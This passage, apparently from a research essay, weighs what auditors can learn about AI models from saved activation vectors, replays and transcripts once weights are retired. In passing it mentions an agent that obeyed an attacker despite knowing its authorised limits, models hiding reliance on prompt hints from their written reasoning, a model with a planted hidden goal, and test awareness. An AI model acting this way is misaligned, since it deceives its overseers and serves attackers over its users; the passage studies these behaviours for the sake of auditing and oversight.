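The networks were also tiny, so the results may not carry over to language models. XOR has only four basic inputs, which leaves few chances for competing explanations to make different predictions, whereas researchers can test a language model on a vast range of text. Méloux and colleagues respond that someone still has to show why the problem would disappear at larger scale. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that recognises handwritten digits.

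The result of an intervention remains valid whichever explanation of the mechanism is correct. An auditor can report, for example, that changing a vector in a certain way lowered the refusal rate from 90% to 20%, and treat any explanation of how the change had that effect as less certain.

### Original vectors, replays and inference from text

The table compares what an auditor can conclude from different kinds of evidence.

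| Claim | Original vector, weights gone | Replayed vector, weights available | Transcript only, weights gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vector occurred | Yes | Yes, apart from numerical drift, if the inputs and settings are right | No |
| It carried information about X | Yes, with a decoder calibrated for this model | Yes, with such a decoder | Only indirectly, from what the model read and wrote |
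| The model used the information | No | Yes, by intervention | No |
| The model acted because of it | No | Often, by repeated interventions | Only as far as its stated reasons are reliable |

A replay with working weights supports stronger claims than an original activation vector without those weights. The original vector is better evidence when a replay might not match the original run, for example because of a fault or unlogged steering. An auditor who has both can insert the original vector into the replay and see what the model does next.

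Inference from text is weakest when it relies on the model's own account of its reasons. Šekrst and Geld describe experiments in which researchers asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly swapped the photographs. Many people then explained why they had chosen the face they had rejected. The researchers could detect this only because they had recorded the original choice. Language models have a comparable problem. They can act on a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in their written reasoning, and they often give the same answer after researchers cut that reasoning short or insert errors.

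Text can still be strong evidence of what information a model had. An agent in the July 2026 attack wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, so it had clearly processed that limit. In Sinha's main test, the visible text predicted the agent's next action as well as the activations did.

### Reading old vectors with new tools

The main argument for keeping raw vectors is that better tools may come later. Anthropic published its natural language autoencoders in May 2026, and an auditor could apply one to a suitable vector saved in 2025. The auditor could not do this with a saved probe score, which discards almost everything in the vector.

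But a new tool has to fit the old model, and building an autoencoder in the usual way requires copies of that model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that an autoencoder trained on one version of a model seems to work on closely related versions, although they did not study this carefully. An autoencoder trained on a surviving version closely related to the retired model might therefore help, but without the original weights an auditor would have few ways to check the results.

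Someone who keeps the weights can train the tool later. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement-learning stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or about $1,700 at the rental price assumed earlier. But someone with the weights can usually also replay the run to regenerate the activations, so saved activations matter most when the weights are gone. New tools are also hardest to build then.

An operator can reduce this problem by saving a calibration set before it retires a model. The set would contain a sample of activations, the text that produced them, and any labels, such as whether the agent went on to obey an attacker. Training a linear probe requires only vectors and labels, so researchers could train new probes without the model's weights. For one layer of Kimi K2, 10,000 vectors take up 143 MB. Researchers could also train a separate model to translate the vectors into text, as the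 inversion attacks without weights do, but this would recover the input, not the model's reasoning.

The choice of layer also limits what later tools can find. In the test with the planted goal, an autoencoder trained on activations from just before the middle of the model produced descriptions that named the goal. Descriptions from one trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific habits that followed from the goal, but not the goal itself.

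A calibration set also can't cover questions that nobody had thought of when it was made. If someone proposes a new kind of hidden state after the weights are gone, researchers can search the saved vectors for it, but they can't run the model on new prompts to check that they have measured the right thing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this kind of check on their measure of test awareness by running Opus 4.6 on rewritten prompts and steering its activations.
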